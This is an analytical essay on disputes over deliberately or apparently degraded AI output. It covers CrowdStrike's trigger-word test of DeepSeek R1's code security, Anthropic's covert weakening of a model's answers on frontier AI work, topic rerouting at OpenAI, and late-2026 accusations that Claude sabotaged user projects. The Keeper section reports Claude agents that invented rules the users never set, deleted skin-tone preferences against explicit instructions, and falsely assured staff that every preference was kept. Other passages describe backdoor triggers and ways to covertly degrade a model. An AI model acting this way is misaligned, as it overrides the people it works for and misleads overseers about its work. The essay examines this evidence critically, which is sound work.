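CrowdStrike's test lacked suitable control words. Its list included "based in the USA", but the USA appears far more often in training text than Tibet. The list had no remote region, ethnic minority or religious movement unconnected to Chinese politics, such as Bhutan, the Kurds or Jehovah's Witnesses. Irrelevant changes of wording often affect a model's answers, as they did when researchers asked GPT-4 to count the items in a list. This weakens CrowdStrike's argument that its phrases should have had no effect on an unbiased model because they were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike also tested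 Western models but did not publish their rates of insecure code with the trigger words. If those models also wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, R1's political training would be a poor explanation.

In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) tested whether less controversial descriptions of the customer affect the security of generated code. They asked seven models for code for eight industries, including healthcare and nuclear power, and checked it with two security scanners. The scanners flagged 14.0 percent of the programs from neutral prompts and 11.4 percent of those from industry prompts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was 10.5 percent for online shops and education, which the researchers added as placebos.

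These results suggest that an ordinary description of the customer has little effect. But the comparison for each industry could reliably detect only differences of at least about 9 points, slightly more than the increase CrowdStrike reported for Tibet. R1 was among the models tested, but it returned code for only 43 percent of the prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran found that two of their nine tasks accounted for almost all of the apparent difference. CrowdStrike doesn't report results by task, so a few tasks could have produced its increase too.

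### The judge and the company

A CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses by hand to check the model that scored the code. The model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. If its mistakes were equally common with and without trigger words, they would tend to make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

A greater risk is that the trigger words influenced the judge. A program for a Uyghur organisation may contain the word "Uyghur" in its page titles or comments, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it removed such words before scoring. Other models are sensitive to this kind of context. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports one test in which Llama 4 wrongly flagged 91 percent of safe C and C++ programs as vulnerable after a neutral prompt, but only 57 percent after a prompt that framed the code positively. CrowdStrike's human check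 covered 85 responses, fewer than one for each version of the prompt, so it couldn't have ruled out a similar problem.

CrowdStrike also sells security products and had a commercial reason to make the result sound alarming. It discussed the research at its own conference, Fal.Con, and released the recording as *Prompted to Fail* (2025). Cyber Daily quotes Adam Meyers, who heads the division that did the work, as calling such a model a "Loyal Language Model" and a supply-chain risk. The written report is more careful and says that R1 won't write insecure code every time a prompt contains a trigger word, and that the company doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

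### Sabotage, association or unfamiliar words

The Post raised the possibility that DeepSeek was sabotaging China's opponents. Such sabotage is technically possible. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that work by Anthropic had shown how to train a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger is present.

But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek sabotaged the code deliberately, and the results don't fit sabotage well. Refusing nearly half of Falun Gong's requests would warn the group not to trust the model, and invalid PHP fails as soon as someone runs it, so users would notice the fault. According to Tom's Hardware, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers, though a Chinese saboteur would presumably want to harm them.

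CrowdStrike suggests the insecure code could be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave harmful advice on other subjects, or wrote that AI should enslave humans. A model didn't do this when users in its training examples had asked for insecure code for a class on security.

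The comparison with R1 is loose. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code and got bad behaviour on other subjects, while CrowdStrike proposes that political training led to insecure code, and only in response to certain words. CrowdStrike describes a simpler mechanism than the name suggests, in which R1 may have learned to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with something bad and carried that association over into its code. This would also fit the high rate for the Islamic State, but CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

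Ordinary sensitivity to unusual words could have a similar effect. The Post suggested that R1 might have seen less good training material connected with Tibet than with the United States. If so, R1 should do about as badly for a customer in Bhutan as for one in Tibet, whereas if political training is the cause, it should do worse for Tibet.

Comparisons between DeepSeek's own models could also help. CrowdStrike reports that a smaller version of R1, built on a Llama model, often showed even stronger effects. This fits poorly with the political explanation, because Casademunt and colleagues had found that this version made far fewer false statements about censored subjects. Odd wording may simply disrupt a smaller model more easily. *R1dacted* reports that DeepSeek-V3, which contributed to R1's training, gave censored answers to the same 10,030 prompts significantly less often than R1. If political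 training causes the insecure code, CrowdStrike's trigger words should affect V3 less than R1.

### Newer Chinese models

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test on newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro. The company used almost the same system prompt as CrowdStrike and added neutral customers such as a restaurant and a personal blog. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives results for code written for the US government and for refusals of government tasks on subjects sensitive in China.

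| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on subjects sensitive in China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

These results don't confirm CrowdStrike's. Booz Allen's technical appendix lists prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong but gives no vulnerability scores for them. The effect Booz Allen emphasises, worse code for American officials, is nearly the opposite of the Post's account of R1. The percentages are again relative, and the company doesn't say how uncertain they are. It scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because of refusals. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the Chinese version of each paired task and accepted the Russian version, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 8 percent for DeepSeek.

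In one published example, V4-Pro handled Falun Gong differently from R1. During its reasoning, it noted that the group was banned in China and decided it would be better to decline, without first planning the program.

Booz Allen wrote that it had no proof that the flaws were intentional, but it called for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that the company sells AI evaluation services and technology work to the government. Heim told Fox News that the study seemed credible but that intentional triggers were "pretty implausible". He suspected a side effect of fine-tuning the model in line with the Party's views and thought the difference in security was probably small in practice. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said Booz Allen had not published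 enough evidence to verify its causal claims.

DeepSeek did not respond to the Post about CrowdStrike's findings, to Fu, or to Fox News about Booz Allen's.

### What would settle it

A decisive experiment would pair each sensitive word with an equally unusual one, such as Tibet with Bhutan, Uyghurs with Kurds, and Falun Gong with Jehovah's Witnesses, whom Russia has banned. The researchers would choose the main comparisons before starting and use the same tasks for every customer. If mentioning Tibet really adds 4.4 percentage points to the rate of insecure code for industrial control systems, they would need about 1,500 scored programs for each phrase, six times as many as CrowdStrike collected for each version of its prompt. They would report refusals separately and compare the customers on tasks that R1 rarely refuses for any of them.

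They would also remove the customer's name from each program before anyone scored it and, where possible, attack the running program to see whether a flaw was real. Security scanners alone would not be enough. When Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran checked 90 programs from tasks on which their scanners had found nothing, 24 were vulnerable.

Running the same test on Western models and DeepSeek-V3 would help identify the cause. If all the models did worse for both Tibet and Bhutan, unfamiliar words would be the likely explanation. If only R1 did worse for Tibet than for Bhutan, its political training would be the leading explanation.

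Researchers could then test that suspicion inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a feature linked to agreement with the Chinese government in a DeepSeek-R1 model. The feature is a pattern in the model's activations that researchers can turn up or down as it runs. They could turn it down while the model wrote code for Tibet. Because any interference might change the code, they could also adjust an unrelated feature by the same amount in a separate run. If the rate of insecure code for Tibet fell to the rate for Bhutan only when they turned down the political feature, that would be strong evidence that the model's political training was making its code less secure.

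## Limits that companies wrote down: Claude Fable 5 and rerouting by topic

Anthropic wrote that it would weaken Claude Fable 5 on one subject, but outsiders had to guess how much weaker the answers were. In most other disputes over degradation, outsiders could see that a model's answers had changed but didn't know whether the company meant to make them worse.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a 319-page document about the model's tests and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reprints much of the card's passage on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with pre-training pipelines, systems that spread training across many machines, or AI chip design, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective. The company wrote that these safeguards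 would "not be visible to the user".

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic and received all the weakened answers, the limit would have applied to at least 30 percent of their requests. They probably sent more than that, so the true share may have been much lower.

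The blogger thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic said it expected almost no other effect on the model's behaviour and promised that Claude would "still respond helpfully". It is hard to see how both statements could be true for a user whose request triggered the limit, since an answer that Anthropic had made less effective would also be less helpful.

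### Three ways to weaken an answer

The card listed three methods as examples but did not specify which of them Fable 5 used. All three depend on a filter that first identifies which requests will get weaker responses.

Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. For example, the company could add an instruction for the model to answer in general terms and leave out working code. The user's message would look the same on screen.

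A steering vector changes the model's activations instead, as in the experiments on refusals in Chinese models. Anthropic could use one to push the model towards superficial answers to flagged requests. This would leave no trace in the prompt, so a user who persuaded the model to repeat its instructions would not discover the steering.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. In its most common form, the add-on changes a large table of weights, W, to

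W + B × A,

where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights between them, or 0.4 percent as many. A server can apply an add-on of this kind to one request and leave it out of the next.

None of these methods changes the original weights, so Anthropic could have used any of them and still truthfully said that Fable 5 had the same underlying weights as Mythos 5. Its assurance that it doesn't change a released model's weights without a new version number would also have been true.

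Anthropic reports in the revised card that early prototypes of these interventions caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with signs of apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase those signs. The prototypes show that such interventions can badly disrupt the model's reasoning, but the distress measure doesn't show how much worse the launched version made the answers.

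### Limits that the user could see

Fable 5's other restrictions rerouted flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user when this happened. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (collecting Claude's answers to train a competing model). Requests were rerouted in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing the models.

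These classifiers made obvious mistakes. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that on 10 June the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback. Anthropic had accepted such errors to release the model sooner, and for the time being it was sending most biology and chemistry requests to Opus.

The cost of the visible fallback is fairly easy to estimate, because Anthropic tested the same weights with and without the safeguards:

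| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5, with fallback | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder programming) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at the command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. If the switch accounts for the whole 3.7-point gap, it lowered the success rate in those attempts by about 18 points. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking skills, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful than Opus 4.8 for hacking. The restrictions therefore had a large effect on hacking and hardly any on ordinary programming.

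### The criticism and the reversal

Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies open models, objected on the day of the release. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible filters, though they could frustrate people. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge "categorically misaligned", meaning it doesn't serve the person using it. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier for AI research too, and suspected the company was protecting its lead.

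Others objected for similar reasons. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the covert approach "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect felt that Anthropic was telling the public it trusted nobody else to do AI research. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, criticized the limit because he worried about people who build AI for research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

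Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's statement to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the ..." The next day Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changes in a changelog. On 12 June it suspended access to both models because of a US government export control directive. The hidden limit could therefore have affected customers for at most about three days.

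Anthropic kept the limit but stopped hiding it. Flagged requests about frontier LLM development now go to Opus 4.8, and the app names the model that answered. The API rejects these requests and returns a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this kind of restriction altogether.

### Was the limit undisclosed?

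Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed Fable 5 quietly sending some requests to a weaker model, and that the model's documentation did not disclose this. The original card contradicts both points. Anthropic had described the limit on page 13, and had written that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model for these requests. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* correctly reported that Anthropic itself had said it was degrading the answers.

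The mistake is understandable, because the same page of the card now describes a different policy, the visible fallback. Only the changelog and a section on the model's welfare mention an earlier version. The original wording survives mainly because bloggers copied it.

Anthropic was also much less open in the launch post than in the card. In the post, it listed the three visible safeguards and promised to inform users whenever one of them applied, but it didn't mention the fourth. It also stated that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in sessions without any fallback, which were more than 95 percent of the total. This was wrong for the few sessions that the hidden limit weakened, because that limit did not cause a fallback. A customer who read only the launch post would have had no reason to doubt the statement.

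Anthropic disclosed that the limit existed, in a place where few customers would look, but planned not to tell the people affected when it applied. Its intent is clearer here than in any of the earlier disputes. It intended both the change and the loss of quality, which was the whole purpose of the limit rather than a tradeoff for something else, such as speed in Claude Code. The passage is very strong evidence that Anthropic planned to do this, because a company has little reason to invent such an embarrassing policy.

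It is weaker evidence about motive. The card gave a safety reason, and Lambert saw a commercial one. A company that wanted to slow its rivals for either reason would write much the same rule.

### Why Anthropic limited the model, and why it hid the limit

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who were building systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the companies it worried about most were the ones most willing to break them.

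*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out some tension between this concern and the rest of the card. Anthropic judged that the model was not close to replacing its own researchers, yet considered it powerful enough to keep from competitors. Both judgments can be correct, because a model that can't replace researchers may still save them a lot of time on well-defined engineering tasks. But if the danger comes from faster AI development in general, Anthropic's own use of the model adds to it. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, made this objection, arguing that if Anthropic used its best model for frontier research and held back everyone else, the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated.

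In a statement that Willison reprinted, Anthropic's developer account gave a more practical reason for secrecy: people can probe a visible safeguard. Someone who sees a notice each time the classifier catches a request can keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. To leave no gaps, the company then has to block a much wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. With a hidden limit, it could block a narrower range and release the model sooner.

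thezvi accepts this reasoning about probing but thinks the hidden limit did more harm than it avoided. Even if only 0.03 percent of requests triggered it, a far larger share of users might suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. In his view, a visible limit that applied ten times as often would have been less disruptive.

He also argues that every AI company restricts some outputs in ways that users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. That is true, but a user who runs into one of these restrictions usually gets a refusal or an obviously cautious reply and can look elsewhere. An engineer who got subtly worse advice from Fable 5 might have built something based on it without noticing the problem.

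Secrecy would also have been least effective against well-funded rivals, who worried Anthropic most. After reading page 13, such a rival could have run thousands of test questions on Fable 5 and other models to find out which subjects triggered the limit, but a student or small company could not have afforded to.

Another advantage of the visible restrictions was that users could complain about them, whereas a user who received a quietly weakened answer by mistake would have had nothing to report. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent by August to reduce false alarms, while still restricting virology and toxicology.

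### The problem for outside evaluation

Researchers who compare models need to know which model they are testing. If a classifier sends a request to Opus 4.8 and notifies them, they can record the change and report Fable 5's results with and without those requests. If the company secretly weakens the answer, they will record it as the best Fable 5 can do. According to Understanding AI, critics feared that the restrictions would hinder this kind of academic work and AI research in the public interest.

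The subject of the limit made this worse, because many people who study AI risk want to know how much a model can help build the next one. A test of that ability would need to include tasks like those on Anthropic's list, such as building training systems for large models. An independent group that ran such a test on Fable 5 could have concluded that the model was less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it was. The result would have been accurate for the product customers could buy but wrong for the model Anthropic's own staff were using.

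Anthropic did let some outsiders examine the model before release. One was METR, which measures how well AI systems handle long tasks. It assessed whether Mythos 5 could automate research and development. This partly answers the objection, but only for evaluators Anthropic had chosen. Anyone else would have had to test the weakened product without knowing which results the limit had affected.

### Did anyone measure the weakening?

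The hidden limit is known only because Anthropic announced it, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of it. The criticism began with the passage in the card, and critics quoted Anthropic's words rather than results of their own, although Engadget credited researchers with noticing the limit. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that many people on Twitter were sure the limit applied to far more than 0.03 percent of requests, but it cites no measurement.

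The passage gave an estimate of how often the limit would apply but not of how much it would weaken an answer. Mythos 5 would have been the best model for comparison if the limit didn't apply to it, but only Anthropic's partners had access. Other testers could have used Opus 4.8 instead. They would have needed two matched sets of tasks, one on training language models across many machines and the other on, for example, running a large database across many machines. They could then have done the same subtraction as for a fall over time, using Opus 4.8's scores in place of the earlier ones.

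If Fable 5 scored 80 percent on the control tasks and 68 percent on the topic tasks, while Opus 4.8 scored 65 percent on both, Fable 5's lead would be 12 points smaller on the topic tasks (3 points instead of 15). With 200 tasks behind each score, the standard error of that 12-point shortfall would be about 6.5 points, so even a shortfall that large would not quite be statistically significant. The testers also couldn't have seen which tasks triggered the limit. If only half of the topic tasks did, the average shortfall would be 6 points, and detecting it would take four times as many tasks. Few outsiders could have prepared and run such a test in three days, and nobody can run it now.

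Individual users had even less chance of finding out. Suppose the limit made every answer it applied to bad, and Fable 5 also gave bad answers to one in ten of all other requests. At Anthropic's estimated rate, the limit would account for only about one bad answer in 330. But at an organisation where it applied to 30 percent of requests, it would account for about four in five. Most customers who suspected sabotage would have been wrong and a few would probably have been right, but the bad answers would have looked the same to both groups.

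The announcement therefore gave people reason to be suspicious but didn't help them confirm their suspicions. It also can't show whether Anthropic has other hidden limits that it didn't write down, and the sabotage accusations of November 2026 raised that doubt again.

### Distressed users of GPT-4o

OpenAI had started to reroute conversations by topic nine months earlier, for a very different purpose. On 2 September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. A week before the announcement, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself had sued the company.

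Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Many of them preferred GPT-4o for its warmth and had recently persuaded OpenAI to bring it back after the launch of GPT-5. They complained that harmless emotional remarks set off the switch too. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing the new system. He said it switched models for single messages, not whole conversations, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if asked.

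OpenAI had announced the plan in advance but not its start date, and it left users to discover each switch themselves. The rerouting was deliberate, but whether it was degradation depends on what one measures. In October OpenAI reported that mental health experts had found fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations. That is the company's own evaluation, but it fits the stated purpose of giving people in distress better answers. Subscribers who wanted GPT-4o's manner and were in no danger still got a worse product.

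### Programmers flagged as cyber risks

The second OpenAI case is closer to Fable 5's visible limits. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. As a precaution, OpenAI had the older GPT-5.2 handle requests that looked like a cyber risk. People who did legitimate security work could verify their identity to get the newer model back.

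OpenAI disclosed this policy at launch, but its system also flagged programmers doing ordinary work. At first, Codex did not show a notice when the model changed, so a programmer could choose GPT-5.3-Codex, receive answers from GPT-5.2 and conclude that the new model was disappointing. OpenAI acknowledged that it had wrongly flagged people and later added a warning.

| Case | What the company intended | What it disclosed | What the user saw |
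|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, September 2025 | Better answers for people in distress | The plan, weeks earlier, but not the start date | The model's name, on request |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Less help for attackers | The policy, at launch | At first, no notice |
| Fable 5, cybersecurity and biology, June 2026 | Less help for attackers and makers of weapons | The policy, in the launch post and the card | A notice each time |
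| Fable 5, frontier LLM development, until the reversal | Less help for developers of rival models | The policy, in the card only | Nothing |

In all four cases the company deliberately restricted what some users could get. Fable 5's hidden limit was the only case in which the company planned to keep the chosen model in place and make its answers worse. Codex users whom OpenAI flagged by mistake could find out what had happened by checking which model had answered. OpenAI had set the rerouting rule deliberately, but it had never meant to give ordinary programmers the older model.

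## A model's admissions and audits by rival models: the Claude sabotage claims of November 2026

In late November 2026, developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, especially work on AI. The accusations spread fastest from the night of 26 November, Thanksgiving in the United States. Anthropic had placed a hidden limit on Fable 5 that June, which made the accusations easier to believe. According to the website Freedom Bunker, the first version of Fable 5's system card was still on Anthropic's site with no changelog, and one critic posted it as proof that the company had admitted to sabotage.

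The accusers relied heavily on Claude's own admissions and on audits of its code by a competing model, Google's new Gemini 4 Neon. Both kinds of evidence had played little part in earlier disputes.

### "It was a mistake"

Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote that if people use Claude models for AI research, "they'll try to sabotage the work at every stage". According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), he added that when he confronted Claude, it would admit "it was a mistake" but not explain. He built DoNotSabotage, a "skill" (a set of instructions for an AI assistant) that sends such work to Astra or Neon instead. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, a Vietnamese news article, reports that he had a contract with Anthropic.

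Drew Breunig, the founder of the company Cmpnd, argued on his blog that questioning a model about its own behaviour proves nothing. He reasoned that a chatbot almost always apologises after a failed session, even if its original decision was right, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

When asked why it did something, Claude writes a plausible reply to the conversation so far, and an apology is a plausible reply to an angry user whose training run failed. Claude has no record of what in its weights led to a particular line of code, and in a new session it may not have its earlier reasoning either. Models can also be bad at judging their own honesty, as the small Qwen model was when researchers asked it about its answers on Chinese politics.

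An apology is evidence of sabotage only if it is more likely after sabotage than after honest work. Suppose Claude apologises 95 percent of the time when it has sabotaged something and 90 percent of the time when it has done nothing wrong. Someone who thought there was a 1 percent chance of sabotage before asking should raise that to about 1.1 percent after the apology.

The most quotable admission is even weaker evidence. When a user pressed Claude about a complaint from another customer, the matchmaking company Keeper, it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop." But this session of Claude was only commenting on a story about someone else's project, and it also wrote that it could not "confirm or rule out a motive".

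An admission can still be a useful lead if, unlike a general apology, it is specific enough to check. In July, users asked GPT-5.6 Sol for its reasoning setting, and an OpenAI employee then confirmed that the company had changed it. If Claude told Schirano which line of code departed from his instructions, anyone with the code could check it.

### Two image models

Astropulse, a pixel artist who makes the Retro Diffusion image models, posted two grids of sprites, the small figures used in video games. The model that Claude had helped him build was still producing broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while the one he built with Neon was producing clean sprites after 4,000. He wrote that "tests passed, it all looked good from my side," but said Claude had built something different from what it described, ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution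 examples.

The step counts may not be comparable. In each step, a model adjusts its weights after seeing a batch of examples, and the developer chooses the size of the batch. In 24,000 steps with 16 images per batch, a model would see 384,000 images, fewer than the 512,000 it would see in 4,000 steps with 128 images per batch. The model's design and the choice of images also matter, and Claude and Neon could have made different decisions about all of these without either sabotaging anything.

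Each assistant also had only one run. Suppose both assistants are equally good and each produces a broken set-up half the time. A developer who tries each once has a one in four chance of seeing Claude fail and Neon succeed. Just as many developers will see the reverse, but they are less likely to post about it, as with GPT-4 in 2023.

Edwin Arbus, who works in communications at Anthropic, raised another objection, telling Astropulse that the test was not side by side, because the Neon session "was started on top of Claude". If so, Neon may have started with Claude's code and a user who already knew what had gone wrong. Arbus asked for the session IDs, which would let Anthropic find the sessions. Astropulse replied the next day that he was "collecting a packet".

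Astropulse's only rough control was an earlier, smaller model, which he said he had built without any of these problems. The difference could mean that Claude had changed, but a larger model is also harder to train and gives an assistant more chances to make mistakes.

His specific complaints are more useful than the pictures. The training code would show how often the model saw high-resolution images, and the session log would show what he asked for and what Claude said it had done. If Claude reported using all the high-resolution images but its code left most of them out, that would be evidence of a false report, whatever Neon achieved later. It would not show whether Claude made a mistake or meant to mislead him.

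### Asking Neon to find sabotage

On 27 November, Jake Kozloski, founder and chief executive of Keeper, wrote that he had asked Neon to audit the company's code "for subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating members' IQ.

He named both the offence and the offender in his request. A model following such a request is likely to look for something that fits, and to describe ordinary faults in the user's words. Neon could find a rule in the code that nobody had asked for, but it could not establish from the code that Claude had broken the IQ model intentionally.

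The more code an auditor reviews, the more likely it is to make false accusations. Kozloski said Keeper was adding about a million lines a week. If that code came in 10,000 changes of 100 lines each, an auditor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless changes as sabotage would make about ten false reports a week.

A developer called Wappy, who is building software for running AI models on one's own computer, gave Neon an even more leading prompt, telling it to find where "opus has put up unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" and not to "sugarcoat numbers". Neon classed 142 of 413 changes by Claude Opus, or 34 percent, as "security theater", precautions that look protective but achieve little. These included fixed limits on text length, which later Claude sessions treated as unchangeable. Neon also found that Wappy's graphics chips were idle 74 to 84 percent of the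 time while Claude agents kept checking their inboxes.

The idle time is a measurement that Wappy can verify. The 34 percent figure depends on what Neon considered unnecessary, and no comparable figure exists for changes made by a person or by Neon itself.

Another audit suggests why such a figure is needed. Youssof Al Toukhi, who runs a mobile game studio, said Claude had treated a four-day-old draft consultation paper as law and broken advertisement tracking for 60 percent of the players testing his game. He counted 58 such policies in the game, but a screenshot from his audit attributed only about 40 of them to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built. Someone looking only for sabotage by Claude might have blamed it for all 58.

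Anthropic's researchers had included a check for false accusations in an experiment earlier that year. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless ones. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models.

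Two harmless models are a very small sample, since an audit that wrongly flagged 78 percent of harmless models would still clear both about 5 percent of the time. The saboteurs had also not learned to conceal what they were doing. Still, unlike Kozloski, Treutlein and colleagues had some evidence that their method didn't flag every model.

He could get some fairly easily by giving Neon pieces of code by Claude, Neon, Astra and his own engineers, with the names removed, and asking it to list every departure from the written instructions. A person who didn't know who had written each piece could then check the list. If Claude's code departed from instructions more often than the others' on comparable tasks, the audit would support part of his accusation.

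### What Keeper's logs add

Hours after his first post, Kozloski published much better evidence, a timeline that an engineer had assembled from Claude's work logs, messages on Slack (the company's chat system) and the history of the code. Claude had divided the work among several agents, separate sessions that each did part of the task. These are the main events:

| Date | Instruction or assurance | What the agents did |
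|---|---|---|
| 15 October | An engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks, including skin tone | |
| 20 October | The head of machine learning said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed | Within about 90 minutes, one agent set ethnicity aside as a "protected trait" and another added skin tone |
| 22 October | Claude told the engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay | A review agent said a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences |
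| 19 November | Claude drafted a message assuring the head of machine learning that the model used all the preferences | Soon afterwards it checked a sample of members and found that a seventh of them had no usable preferences about looks |
| 20 November | | An agent on a new task applied the rule that "skin tone is protected" |

Laurenzo's Claude Code logs showed that Claude's working habits had changed, but Keeper's logs contain explicit instructions and code that contradicts them. Anyone who sees the instructions and the code can confirm this without trusting an apology or an audit. Kozloski also published redacted exhibits, including the change that put the rule into the live service. That change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as a co-author.

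Keeper said that about 6.5 percent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" also lost the preference for blue eyes. Nearly a quarter of the losses included other traits like this. The same rule also discarded preferences that mentioned features Keeper's model didn't track, such as freckles. Freckles aren't usually considered a protected trait, so at least part of the rule looks like clumsy programming.

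The timeline is one side's selection of events, and Neon wrote its summary. But Kozloski invited two people to check the logs, and one of them, who writes as Crémieux, publicly disputed his claim that the change was silent, though not that it had happened. Crémieux pointed out that on 22 October Claude had told the engineer "the fix drops those preferences". The summary that accompanied the code for review also mentioned the dropped preferences.

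Kozloski replied that nobody at Keeper read every line and that "only an automated bot" had reviewed this code. That explains why the company missed the warning, but it also means Claude did not completely hide the deletion. Others thought the engineers had ignored a request for permission, because the logs contained the words "unless you say yes". Kozloski said those words concerned a different question, and that Claude had said it would keep members' written preferences by default.

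He also accused Claude of lying when it wrote that every preference was in. The statement was false, since the code had been discarding preferences for about four weeks. Whether it was a lie depends on what information the agent had when it drafted the message. The note about the missing preferences came eleven minutes after the draft, and the agent may have relied on the October assurance without checking the code. If it then left the message uncorrected, that was a serious failure even if the original error was honest.

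One social media user mocked Kozloski for complaining that Claude wouldn't help with a skull-measuring app. But someone who thinks Claude was right to object to sorting people by skin tone can still want it to object openly. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* points out that a plain refusal is easier to deal with than a change that a developer discovers hours later.

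None of this evidence covers the IQ model. Kozloski's only evidence for that accusation was Neon's finding, and he said he was still collecting the logs.

### Anthropic's reply

Arbus answered on the evening of 27 November. "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," he wrote, adding that it sometimes makes mistakes, which other agents may identify. In reply to Schirano, he said that Anthropic does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves its models. He acknowledged that the company had done so for the first two days after Fable 5's release and called that a mistake. He also asked Schirano for details and offered a call, which Schirano said he would accept.

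Arbus attributed some of the behaviour to "overcaution", in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". According to Soha, Arbus said this also happened outside machine learning, in models such as Opus 5.5, and in Anthropic's own work.

Keeper's logs fit this explanation well. One agent invented a rule, a second extended it, and a third applied it a month later as if Keeper had asked for it. This is more likely in long tasks, because an agent often receives only a summary of the earlier work. "An agent decided to set skin tone aside" can become "skin tone is protected", and the next agent cannot tell that no person made the decision. Wappy's fixed limits and Al Toukhi's draft law look similar. Overcaution explains Astropulse's problems less well, since slowing a training run or leaving out high-resolution sprites isn't obviously cautious.

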